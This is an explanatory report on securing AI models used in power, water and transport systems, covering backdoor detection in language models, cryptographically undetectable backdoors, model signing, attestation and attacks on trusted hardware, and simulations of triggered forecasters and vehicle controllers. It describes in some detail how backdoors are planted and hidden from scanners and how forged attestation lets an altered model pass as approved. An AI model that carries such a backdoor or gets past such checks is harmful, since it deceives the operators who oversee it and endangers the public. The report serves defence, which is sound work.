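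Triggers based on meaning are harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues knew the planted behaviour and tried to work out what triggered it, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for producing prompts close to the trigger. On one backdoored Llama model, it ranked closely related phrases first, but none activated the backdoor, so an inspector would have had a useful hint but no proof. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training the suspect model to state its own trigger.

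### Readings of internal activity

A probe is a simple detector that reads the signals inside a model while it processes a request. The probe calculates v · h, where h is the list of signals at one layer and v is a direction learned from examples, and raises an alarm when the result exceeds a threshold.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected when models with planted backdoors were about to misbehave. Their AUROC was above 99 per cent, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered request scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99 per cent of the time. The probes worked even when built from general questions that did not contain the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of triggered and ordinary prompts in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, using known triggers.

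Probes are better suited to monitoring a deployed model than to inspecting it beforehand, because they can detect a backdoor only once it activates. A water utility could run a probe alongside an assistant and withhold any answer the probe flagged. The utility would need access to the model's internal signals, which most commercial services don't provide.

Detecting a trigger does not make it possible to switch off the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* found that the internal features that respond to a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour it sets off. Harabor and colleagues tried to suppress backdoors in 16 models by shifting the models' internal signals along a probe's direction, but this worked no better than shifting them in random directions.

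### What "undetectable" means

In practice, the methods above miss some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that there are some backdoors no practical method could detect, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold.

Their example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns a backdoored classifier h̃ and keeps a secret key k. The classifier answers 1 for approval and −1 for refusal. For any application x, the key lets the company calculate a slightly different application x′ such that

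h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

Let h be a classifier from honest training. "Undetectable" means that for every efficient test A,

|P(A(h̃) = "backdoored") − P(A(h) = "backdoored")|

is negligibly small. The test would flag honest and backdoored classifiers equally often, so its verdict would tell the bank nothing. "Efficient" excludes tests whose running time grows too fast to be practical, such as trying every possible key. The strength of the result depends on what the bank may examine:

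| | Black-box version | White-box version |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank can examine | Answers to any questions it asks | The weights, structure, training data and random numbers |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple types of network |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice or statistical problems are hard |
| What the attacker changes | Adds a signature check to the classifier | Only the random numbers used in training |
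| Effect of further training | The backdoor can survive | Unknown |

A one-way function is easy to calculate and hard to reverse. If such functions exist, so do secure digital signatures. In the black-box version, the attacker adds a check that treats part of each input as a signature and flips the model's answer if the signature is valid. The bank could query the model for years without guessing a valid signature. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check, so someone who inspected the model's structure might notice it.

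The white-box version hides the backdoor even from a bank that reads everything. Its main example is a network called Random Fourier Features, which calculates

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

Honest training draws the numbers gᵢ at random and learns only the wᵢ. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a special distribution, so that adding the key to x shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of each cosine, and therefore of the whole sum. Telling these numbers from ordinary random ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much post-quantum cryptography relies on these problems being hard. The second type of network has one hidden layer of random units, and its backdoor depends on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in random data.

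The theorem rules out a general scanner guaranteed to find every backdoor, but it does not show that the backdoors attackers actually plant are undetectable. The white-box proof covers networks whose first layer stays random, whereas developers of modern language models train all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept, and they suspect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would not meet their definition of undetectability.

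*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved a related limit on attackers. If the rule that decides which inputs are triggers reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, an attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. But the defender first has to obtain examples of the trigger, which is often the hardest part. The limit does not apply to the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which are planted through the random numbers used in training.

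An operator may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a classifier's answers over copies of an input with slight noise added prevents small changes to the input from reversing the result. The guarantee fails if the attacker can make changes larger than the noise, and adding more noise makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs.

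### How much does an alarm prove?

The meaning of an alarm depends on how common tampering is among the models tested. Suppose a hub scans 10,000 models, of which 10 are tampered with, using a test that finds 90 per cent of tampered models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones:

- True alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Only 9 of the 109 flagged models, or about 8 per cent, are tampered with. In general, if a share π of models is tampered with, the test finds a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the probability that a flagged model is tampered with is

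πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

If one model in ten were tampered with, as might be true of files from a supplier that attackers had broken into, the same alarm would be right 91 per cent of the time.

A second test can remove most of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 8 true alarms and 1 false one would remain. But the mistakes may be related, since a natural trojan could set off both tests.

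None of these studies has shown a false-alarm rate as low as 1 per cent for language models. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would have a 25 per cent chance of correctly clearing all 13 clean models in Microsoft's test. Researchers would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 per cent. The LoRA method's 2 per cent limit would allow up to 200 false alarms in the example.

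Some scanners give inconclusive results. The one in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) correctly identified three backdoored models but marked all five clean models "suspicious", so an operator who followed its recommendations could not have approved any of the clean ones.

A clean result also lowers the probability that a model has been tampered with. In the example, the hub passes 9,891 models, one of which has been tampered with, so the risk for someone who downloads one of these at random is about 1 in 9,900, down from 1 in 1,000 before screening. The hub has to pay people to examine the 109 flagged models.

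## How can an operator prove that the approved model is the one running?

An operator that has approved a model needs to know that this model is producing the answers, and not an altered copy like the one that served Prime Intellect's customers. Cryptography can confirm this with much more certainty than a backdoor scan can offer, but it requires a chain of checks, each of which relies on an assumption.

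| Check | What it proves | What the operator still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one somebody hashed earlier | The reference hash is genuine |
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key approved the file | Nobody has stolen the key, and its holder knew what was in the file |
| Record of origin | A particular build system made the file from listed inputs | The build system was honest and the inputs were clean |
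| Check at loading | The program received the approved bytes | The loading program is genuine, and nothing changes the bytes later |
| Attestation | A genuine chip started the approved software | The chip's secret keys are safe, and the software has no serious flaws |
| Check during use | The data covered by the check have not changed | The check is genuine and covers everything that affects the answers |

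### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size, and no published method can create a different file with the same hash. The weak point of the check is the recorded hash that the file is compared against. As Dhekne (2026) notes in *Modelstamp*, an attacker who can replace both the file and its recorded hash can make the two match.

Modelstamp, a tool that checks model files before Python loads them, can protect the recorded hash with a secret that the file's creator and user share. But anyone who knows the secret can approve a file, so the check does not show who approved it. A digital signature identifies the signer because it is made with a private key that nobody else should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

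A model usually consists of several files, and changing the tokenizer or the settings can alter its answers as surely as changing the weights. The OpenSSF Model Signing standard, from the Open Source Security Foundation, therefore covers them together. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, the signing program applies a hash function H to each file, makes a list M of the files and their hashes, then signs the list:

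M = (name₁, H(file₁)), …, (nameₙ, H(fileₙ))

s = Sign(private key, M)

The signature goes in a separate file, so the developer does not have to repackage the model. Signers can use their organisation's existing keys and certificates, or they can use the Sigstore service, which ties a signature to an online identity and removes the need to store a long-lived key.

Version 1.0 of the signing software came out on 4 April 2025, according to Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, and the file format became a formal specification in June. NVIDIA says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF also reports working with Kaggle, Google's data science site, on a prototype that signs models automatically when developers upload them. In March 2026, the Coalition for Secure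 AI (2026) published a signing guide that sets out maturity levels for organisations to work towards.

Signing helps only if users check the signatures, a step missing from the coding patterns that Nguyen, Le and Babar identified.

### A signature on a backdoored model is valid

A valid signature shows that a model file has not changed since it was signed, but gives no information about how the model was trained. Suppose a supplier unknowingly trains a demand forecaster on poisoned data, then signs the finished model on Monday. When a grid operator checks the signature on Tuesday, it is valid because the file is the one the supplier signed. If an attacker edits the weights on Wednesday, the next check fails.

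Modelstamp has the same limit. Dhekne assumes that the model was trustworthy when the user recorded its hash, and acknowledges that an already malicious model can pass every later check. The same problem occurred in software when the early infected releases of Ultralytics had genuine publish attestations.

Signatures can still help identify whoever is responsible. Google (2023) argued that a tampered model like PoisonGPT would either fail the signature check or lead investigators back to the person who signed it. But an impostor can sign an altered model with their own key, and the signature will be valid for that key. Users are protected only if they specify whose signature they expect. For Sigstore signatures, the OpenSSF software requires users to name both the signer and the service that confirmed the signer's identity.

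An old model also keeps its valid signature. If a supplier replaces a flawed forecaster with a corrected version, an attacker could put the flawed one back, and it would pass the signature check. Dhekne's tests confirmed that Modelstamp accepts an old file together with its old record. An operator therefore needs its own list of currently approved versions.

### Records of origin

Fine-tuning and conversion each change a model's hash, so the model must be measured and signed again after either one (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*).

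A record of origin links a model file to the file it was made from. For a model with rounded weights, it might list the version of the conversion program, the server it ran on, and the hashes of the input and output files. An investigator can follow these records back to the base model. SLSA, a specification for ordinary software, describes how to record the way a program was built, and Google proposed in 2023 to extend it to models.

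The record is unreliable if an attacker controls the conversion server, because they could produce an altered model and a false record of how it was made. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) therefore recommends that the build system also prove its own state, with the evidence traced back to hardware that the operator trusts.

Training data is the weakest part of these records. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues listed data sources among the details they still planned to add to the signing format. Even a complete list would show only which datasets the developer used, not whether they were poisoned. But if someone later found poisoned documents in one of those datasets, operators could use the list to identify which of their models were trained on it.

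### Checking one file and running another

Many programs open a model file, hash it and compare the result with the approved value. Then they give the file's path to a machine-learning library, which opens the file again. If an attacker replaces the file between the check and the second opening, the library loads a model that nobody has checked. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

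In November 2026, Li, Ma and Yan (*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*) measured the effects of this error. Their service combined a small public language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a private LoRA adapter. They wrote two loading programs that made the same hash check. One kept the checked bytes in memory and built the model from them, while the other let the library reopen the file. The researchers then replaced the public model's weights at different times.

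| Time of replacement | Program that used the checked bytes | Program that reopened the file |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | Normal answers | The same answers |
| Before the check | Refused to load the model | Refused to load the model |
| After the check | All 180 answers unchanged | All 180 answers changed |

The researchers chose when to make the replacement, so the test shows the consequence of the error but not how easily an attacker could time the replacement. The attacker would also need write access to the file.

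Another solution is to remove permission to change the model files. When Li, Ma and Yan put the files in a read-only system image, both programs gave identical answers in all 144 comparisons, and all 24 attempts to write to the files failed. A utility that cannot change its machine-learning library could therefore store its models on a read-only disk. Loading the model directly from the checked bytes took a median of 6.2 seconds, compared with 5.6 seconds for reopening the file, but the times varied so much that the difference may be due to chance.

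A file can also pass its check and still have no effect. A LoRA adapter changes a model's answers only if the program applies it with a scale above zero. The researchers loaded the correct adapter with a scale of zero, and in all 144 tests the model behaved as if the adapter were absent. A utility that relied on an adapter to teach a general model about its network would have to check the scale as well as the file.

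### How long does a check take?

Modelstamp took 0.032 seconds to check a file of 10 MiB and 3.334 seconds for one of 1 GiB, or about 310 MiB a second. A language model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 140 GB. At the same speed, which is about 325 million bytes a second, the check would take

140,000,000,000 / 325,000,000 ≈ 431 seconds

or about seven minutes. This is an extrapolation, because the largest file Dhekne tested was about 130 times smaller. A faster processor could shorten the time and a slow disk could lengthen it. But Spoczynski and Melara likewise estimate several minutes for a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor.

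Seven minutes is a minor delay for a utility that installs three models a year, but engineers at a cloud service that starts extra copies of a model whenever demand rises may be tempted to skip the check. A slow check can also give an attacker more time to tamper with the file. If the program will reopen the file after the check, the attacker can change the beginning while the program is still hashing the end.

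GPUs can hash much faster by working on many pieces at once. The usual method is a Merkle tree, which hashes each piece separately and then hashes the hashes. For four pieces, the final value is

root = H( H(H(c₁), H(c₂)), H(H(c₃), H(c₄)) )

A change to any piece changes the root. If fine-tuning alters only c₃, the program can reuse the stored value for the first two pieces and recalculate the rest. The method also works for a model too large for the GPU's memory, because the GPU can hash one piece at a time.

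Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that GPU hashing made the time-critical phase of checking a model up to 269 times faster. A seven-minute check should still take longer than the 1.6 seconds this speedup implies, because 269 is the best case for one phase and is relative to a different baseline. Reading the file would also become the slowest step, since a disk that delivers 5 GB a second needs 28 seconds to read 140 GB.

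Spoczynski and Melara, of Intel Labs, also describe cutting the time to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. Their main argument for using the GPU is that an attacker may be able to change the weights on the way if the CPU checks them and then sends them to the GPU. Checking them on the GPU reduces this risk, but the operator still has to trust the GPU's own report of the result. Spoczynski and Melara list hardware proof of that report as a feature of future Intel systems.

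An unchanged model may behave differently after an update to the software around it. Modelstamp therefore also records the Python version and the versions of selected libraries. In 14 tests, it correctly warned about changes to libraries that the model needed and ignored changes to others. It compares the libraries' version numbers but not their contents, so it would miss a library that an attacker altered without changing its version number.

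### What attestation adds

The program that checks the model needs protection from anyone who controls the server, and trusted execution environments are meant to provide it. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an account in which these environments separate three roles: the cloud provider runs the chip, the chip's manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data.

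On server processors, the main versions are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Both protect a whole virtual machine, which is a software computer running inside a physical one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that is supposed to stay inside the chip, so the server's own operating system and administrators cannot read that memory.

Large models usually run on GPUs, which need similar protection. Microsoft warns that an unprotected path to a GPU can let a privileged host read or change decrypted weights. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode, in which the protected virtual machine and the GPU exchange encrypted data through a shared area of memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of this mode, calls it a major step forward but finds that, although it encrypts most of the data, it leaves some information about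 the messages unencrypted.

Attestation lets someone elsewhere check what the protected machine is running:

1. While the machine starts, it hashes the firmware, the operating system and the application, and the chip keeps the results.
2. The customer sends the machine a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The chip signs a report containing the hashes and a value that depends on the random number and on the encryption key of the customer's connection.
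4. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with the approved values.
5. If everything matches, the customer sends its data, or a key service releases the key that decrypts the model.

Li, Ma and Yan write the last decision as a combination of four conditions:

release = genuine report AND acceptable platform AND approved software AND correct connection

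The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old report. The condition on the connection stops a dishonest server from forwarding a genuine report from another machine and then receiving the data itself.

The researchers tested this on real TDX hardware. The checks accepted all three normal starts and rejected two altered ones. In one of the altered starts, the program still reported its old name, but its hash had changed. Neither the key nor any user data reached the altered machines. The checks also rejected all 18 false combinations of random number, connection and other details that the researchers tried.

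But the cloud provider's platform reported that its security software was out of date. A strict policy would have rejected even the normal starts, so the researchers made an explicit exception. Operators who rent servers may also have to choose between rejecting every available machine and accepting known weaknesses.

### From approved software to approved weights

An attestation report normally covers the software that started, so on its own it may reveal nothing about the weights. Microsoft notes that "a clean runtime can still execute a poisoned artifact". To cover the weights too, the operator can build the list of approved model hashes into the software that the chip measures. The report then proves that the machine started a loading program that accepts only those files. The operator still has to know that the program does this correctly, because a hash only identifies the program.

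The parties therefore have to agree in advance on what to approve. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists signed files, measured builds, permitted network connections and rules about logging. It adds that high-security deployments may still require source code review.

Releasing a key only after attestation enforces these rules. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model's developer delivers encrypted weights, and a machine must prove it is running the approved software before it receives the key. Microsoft Azure offers a similar service that compares the properties in an attestation report with a policy the customer has set.

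Key release protects the approved weights, but it cannot stop a dishonest host from answering customers with a different, unencrypted model. Customers can rule this out only by checking a report tied to their own connection. If a utility buys forecasts from an outside service, the provider would need to offer such reports, and the utility's software would need to check them every time it connects.

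Attestation can fail without an attack. NVIDIA permanently switches off faulty memory channels in some GPUs, which changes their measured state, and its older drivers wrongly treated this as a mismatch. Operators need a procedure for investigating failures, or staff may get used to overriding them.

### Costs and current use

In the service that Li, Ma and Yan built, remote requests took 0.94 per cent longer than direct calls to the model inside the same protected machine. Both ran under TDX, so this figure includes the time added by the secure connection and the service software, but not by TDX itself. The service and the direct calls gave identical answers in all 400 test dialogues. The model had only 0.6 billion parameters and ran on a CPU rather than a GPU.

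How much memory encryption slows a model depends heavily on the hardware, the model's size and the number of requests in each batch. An operator can measure the slowdown by timing its own model with encryption on and off. The slowdown tends to be greatest when large amounts of data move between the CPU and the GPU.

The technology is in wide use. Microsoft made virtual machines with Intel TDX generally available on Azure in 2026, according to Thales' *Unlocking High Value Enterprise Data for Confidential AI*. Google announced protected servers with NVIDIA H100 GPUs in May 2025, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. Meta uses AMD's version for AI features in WhatsApp. NVIDIA has published a design for running encrypted models on customers' own machines.

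Thales warns that one cloud company may supply the hardware, check the attestation and hold the keys. Thales sells key-management products, so it has an interest in raising this concern, but the concern is reasonable. Attestation is much less useful to a customer who distrusts the company doing all three.

### Checks after start-up

To cover the time after start-up, Microsoft recommends treating access to the model as a lease that expires unless the machine keeps supplying fresh evidence that it is in an approved state. This evidence has to include new measurements, because a report that only repeats the hashes from start-up will not reveal a later change to the weights in memory.

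Repeatedly hashing the weights can reveal such a change, but at Modelstamp's speed a program could check a 140 GB model at most once every seven minutes, and it would have to share the processor with other work. Faster GPU hashing would make more frequent checks practical. Memory encryption alone does not replace these checks, because its server versions lack the integrity guarantees and replay protection of earlier designs (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). SILK, the experimental design that checks data as they enter the processor, would offer closer protection against memory faults.

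### Attacks with physical access

In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the newest server processors from Intel and AMD. The attacker must control the server's operating system and place a small device between a memory module and its slot. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about 170,000 dollars, but the researchers built theirs from second-hand parts for under 1,000 dollars.

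The attack exploits a trade-off between security and speed in memory encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same result until the key changes. Someone who watches the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values and gradually learn secrets. Intel's older chips for personal computers avoided this with stronger encryption, but they had to protect only a few hundred megabytes. Servers protect up to terabytes, and the stronger method would slow them down too much.

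The researchers extracted an attestation signing key from a fully updated Intel machine. With it, they could produce valid reports for computers that had no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check with a report from another computer's GPU. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, explains that this worked because NVIDIA's reports were not tied to a particular virtual machine. An attacker with these abilities could run an altered model on an ordinary server and still convince customers that it was the approved one.

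Two other attacks published in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with the older DDR4 memory. They too required someone to install a device in the machine.

The manufacturers replied that they had never promised protection against physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix. AMD gave the same answer to Battering RAM, but it did issue updates for a separate attack that required physical access, as an extra precaution. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical security, together with controls such as Intel's, reduces the risk to its GPUs.

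These limits were not always clear to customers. Goodin found that NVIDIA had said its technology protected against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and that more than a dozen other organisations had given confusing, misleading or false descriptions.

New hardware will not solve the problem soon. Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors with a software update, and *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix as of 2026. Other measures are available now:

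- Intel has revoked the key behind a public demonstration of TEE.fail, so up-to-date verifiers should reject reports made with it. Verifiers that still use a list from before 9 November 2025 will accept them.
- Some services now check that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept reports only from individual processors on an approved list.

Intel can revoke only the keys it knows attackers have stolen, and a customer has to trust whoever confirms a server's location.

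For a utility, the risk depends on where the model runs. Large cloud data centres have guards and strict access rules, so installing a device there is much harder than at an unstaffed pumping station, where the cabinet may have only a lock. If the station also has no network connection, it cannot receive new revocation lists automatically, and its equipment could keep accepting a stolen key until an engineer visits. Microsoft advises disconnected sites to use local checks and to delay risky operations if the hardware cannot provide acceptable evidence.

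### Attacks by software alone

In 2026, researchers also published attacks that need no device. These are more serious in one respect, because a malicious cloud provider is the kind of attacker that trusted execution environments are meant to stop.

In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that let a malicious host read and change the memory of virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. Tom's Hardware reports that it worked every time and could also forge attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, which appears to describe the same flaw, says an attacker needs administrator access and lists released and planned fixes.

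In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described how software could extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's older EPYC Milan processors. An update can fix the flaw that exposed such a secret, but an attacker who has already copied the secret still has it.

*TDXRay*, by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), is more about data privacy than the model's identity. Intel's chips encrypt a virtual machine's memory, but the host shares some physical hardware with the virtual machine and can infer some of its data from traces such as timing. Intel replied, in a document also titled *TDXRay* (2026), that programmers can prevent this by following its guidance.

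Software flaws are easier to repair than the weakness in memory encryption, provided the operator installs the updates and rejects reports from machines that lack them. Exceptions like the one Li, Ma and Yan had to make are therefore more dangerous outside a laboratory.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI in protected hardware, released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. It lets a model's developer decide which machines can decrypt the weights after they leave the developer's servers. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a procedure much like the key release above. The receiving machine sends attestation reports for its processor and, if required, its GPU to a key service, which encrypts the key so that only that running program can use it. The developer can later withdraw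 access.

OPAQUE says it has completed this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the key service and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation reports and a placeholder key. All 91 checks in the public test suite pass, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs, so they show only that the program follows its own rules. A buyer would have to repeat the exchange on the hardware it intends to use before relying on the system.

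A stolen attestation key would also defeat the standard, because the key service cannot distinguish a report signed by a genuine chip from one signed by a thief. OPAQUE acknowledges the published physical attacks and does not claim to have solved them.

OPAQUE designed the standard mainly to protect developers from customers who might copy their models. A grid operator would gain some assurance that only approved software can open the weights, but it would also depend on the key service and on the developer's continued permission. If the operator lost either during a restart, it could be unable to run a correctly signed model already on its disk. Before signing a contract, the operator should find out how long a machine can run without contacting the key service and who can withdraw the key.

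## What could forced outputs do to power, water and transport systems?

If an altered model gets past all these checks, the harm it can do depends on how the operator uses its outputs. A demand forecast passes through schedules and control-room staff before it affects any equipment, whereas a model that controls traffic lights affects drivers within seconds.

### How operators use models today

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, describes uses of AI at each level of a plant's control systems. Close to the machinery, some local controllers run small models that spot anomalies, balance loads or help keep the process in a safe state. At higher levels, models check for early signs of equipment faults, predict maintenance needs and make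 recommendations to operators. Large language models typically run only in the business network. The list mixes established uses with potential ones and does not separate power, water and transport, so it does not show how common each use is.

Grid operators report more limited uses of AI. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90 per cent of the state's electric load. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT reported using two forecasting tools, one for the charge in batteries and one for the consumption of large flexible customers. It was still developing a detector for abnormal market prices, and it listed advice to operators in emergencies only as a future possibility. PJM (2024), another US grid operator, described its work with AI as exploration.

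New York's utilities use AI for inspections, outage modelling and customer service (King, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*). The state's regulator will require them to report on their AI operations twice a year (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*). State regulators consider the growing use of AI a new risk to critical infrastructure (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). Models may soon have a larger role, because the US Energy Department is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*).

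The same false output matters differently in each kind of use:

| Use | Example | Possible effect of a forced output | What could still prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Tomorrow's solar power | Too little power in reserve | Staff, reserves and live measurements |
| Advice to a person | A recommended pump speed | Staff take a wrong action | The person's judgement and other instruments |
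| Detection | An alarm for a fault or intruder | A real problem goes unnoticed | Other alarms and protective devices |
| Direct control | The next traffic-light phase | The process changes at once | Fixed limits and protective devices |

CISA advises operators to limit direct control by AI without a person involved, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. It adds that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". But a person who has stopped checking the model's outputs is a weaker safeguard than the table implies. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, and staff would have good reason to trust a backdoored model that had been right for a year.

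### A false forecast in a power network

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, simulated a backdoor in a model that forecasts conditions in a distribution network, the local network that carries electricity to homes and businesses. They used four standard test networks with 13 to 123 connection points. The model forecast conditions for the next 24 hours, including solar output, and a planning program used the forecast to schedule equipment. They then calculated how each schedule would have worked in the conditions that actually occurred.

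Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can poison the training data, put a trigger into the measurements the model later reads, and see the inputs and outputs of both the model and the planning program, but has no access to the model's structure or weights. But their procedure also trains the forecasting model, so it fits a dishonest supplier better than an outsider.

| Planning task | Excess cost, clean model | Excess cost, triggered backdoor | Violations, clean model | Violations, triggered backdoor |
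|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11.0% | 87.3% | 0.12% | 0.80% |
| Batteries and power purchases | 1.3% | 18.5% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| Both, with car charging | 3.1% | 27.8% | 0.14% | 0.48% |

These figures are averages over the four networks. Excess cost is the cost above that of the best schedule possible with perfect knowledge. For voltage control, "cost" means lost power plus penalties for bad voltages. Violations are mainly voltages more than 5 per cent above or below normal.

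The backdoor raised costs considerably, but violations stayed below 1 per cent on average. An operator might therefore first notice the attack as several days of high costs. Without the trigger, the backdoored model's errors were close to those of a clean model. Two anomaly detectors did no better than guessing on the poisoned data.

The simulation had no staff to question the forecast, no second forecast to compare it with and no protective devices to disconnect overloaded lines. The figures therefore show what a false forecast could do if nobody challenged it.

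### From the forecast to a power cut

In a case study on the 33-point network, the triggered model forecast too much solar power. The planning program did not charge the battery enough in advance, so the network ran short of power in the evening, bought electricity at peak prices and interrupted car charging. The settings of the transformer and capacitors that regulate voltage did not change.

A simplified example shows how the shortage arises. Suppose demand in the early evening is 10 megawatts (MW), and the connection to the main grid can supply 6. The model forecasts 3 MW of solar power, so the program keeps enough charge in the battery to supply the remaining 1 MW. If the panels produce only 1 MW, then

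shortfall = demand − grid supply − solar − battery = 10 − 6 − 1 − 1 = 2 MW

The false forecast leads to a power cut only if every safeguard along the way fails or is absent:

| Step | What could stop it | Included in the simulation? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model forecasts too much solar power | Staff compare it with a second forecast | No |
| 2. The program leaves the battery partly empty | A rule requires spare capacity | Not described |
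| 3. Solar output falls short | The operator buys more power | Yes, at peak prices |
| 4. Demand exceeds the available supply | The operator cuts car charging | In one of two versions |
| 5. A line overloads or its voltage falls | A protective relay disconnects the line | No |
| 6. Customers on that line lose power | Staff restore supply by another route | No |

ERCOT's forecasts of battery charge are an example of the first safeguard, because they average the results of seven models. If one model were 30 per cent too high and the other six were correct, the average would be only about 4 per cent too high. Averaging would help much less if an attacker had poisoned data that all seven models learned from.

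ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, calculates once a year how much reserve capacity, known as ancillary services, it needs to arrange. It acknowledges that this method can sometimes underestimate the need. Reserves that cover ordinary forecast errors might not cover an error that an attacker deliberately made large.

The fourth step made the greatest difference in the case study. The attack led to extra costs and interrupted charging when the operator could cut car charging at any time, but when the operator could not, the planning program found no schedule that met all the network's limits. Chen and colleagues describe this as a severe security failure, but they did not simulate a blackout, and they note that the outcome depends on each utility's equipment.

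At the fifth step, a relay would protect the line from damage by cutting off the customers the line serves. The likely result is a local power cut, unless the shortage is large enough to affect the wider grid.

A control room can work with false data for a long time before staff notice. ERCOT found that most abnormal prices in its real-time market came from incorrect inputs to the program that dispatches power stations. Its existing rule-based checks could miss some of these problems for more than six months. These errors affected prices and were not attacks.

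### Direct control of traffic and vehicles

A model that controls equipment directly skips the first steps of that path. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) simulated a traffic-light controller at a real junction in Cologne. The attacker exaggerated the number of vehicles waiting on one of the four roads by up to 20 per lane, which led the controller to make bad decisions even though nobody had tampered with the model.

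The average wait rose from about 5 seconds to 15 or 16. The attacker could also place most of the delay on the other three roads. The study covered only one junction, so it did not measure whether queues would spread to others. It also left out defences such as checking the reports for physically implausible traffic.

The controller could choose only from eight phases, none of which gave conflicting streams of traffic a green light. If the list of phases is stored outside the model, a tampered controller has the same eight choices. It could delay traffic, perhaps including ambulances, but could not directly give conflicting streams a green light at the same time.

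A model that drives a vehicle has no such short list of safe choices. *Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020), an early simulation study, examined an automated car that smooths traffic on a circular road. The attacker retrained the car's controller with poisoned data. When the trigger occurred, the car either caused congestion or crashed into the vehicle in front. Performance without the trigger fell by at most 1 per cent.

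*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes a similar result at an intersection. The simulated car normally waited for another vehicle to turn, but when the trigger was present it began to stop, then drove on and hit the other vehicle. An emergency brake that did not depend on the tampered model might prevent such a crash.

### A detector that stays silent

A tampered detector can do harm without changing any equipment, because failures it doesn't report can continue. Suppose a plant has ten serious faults a year and its detector misses 20 per cent of them, or two. An attacker who raises the miss rate to 70 per cent would make it miss seven. The attacker does not have to cause the faults, although the missed alarms would most benefit an attacker who plans a second attack.

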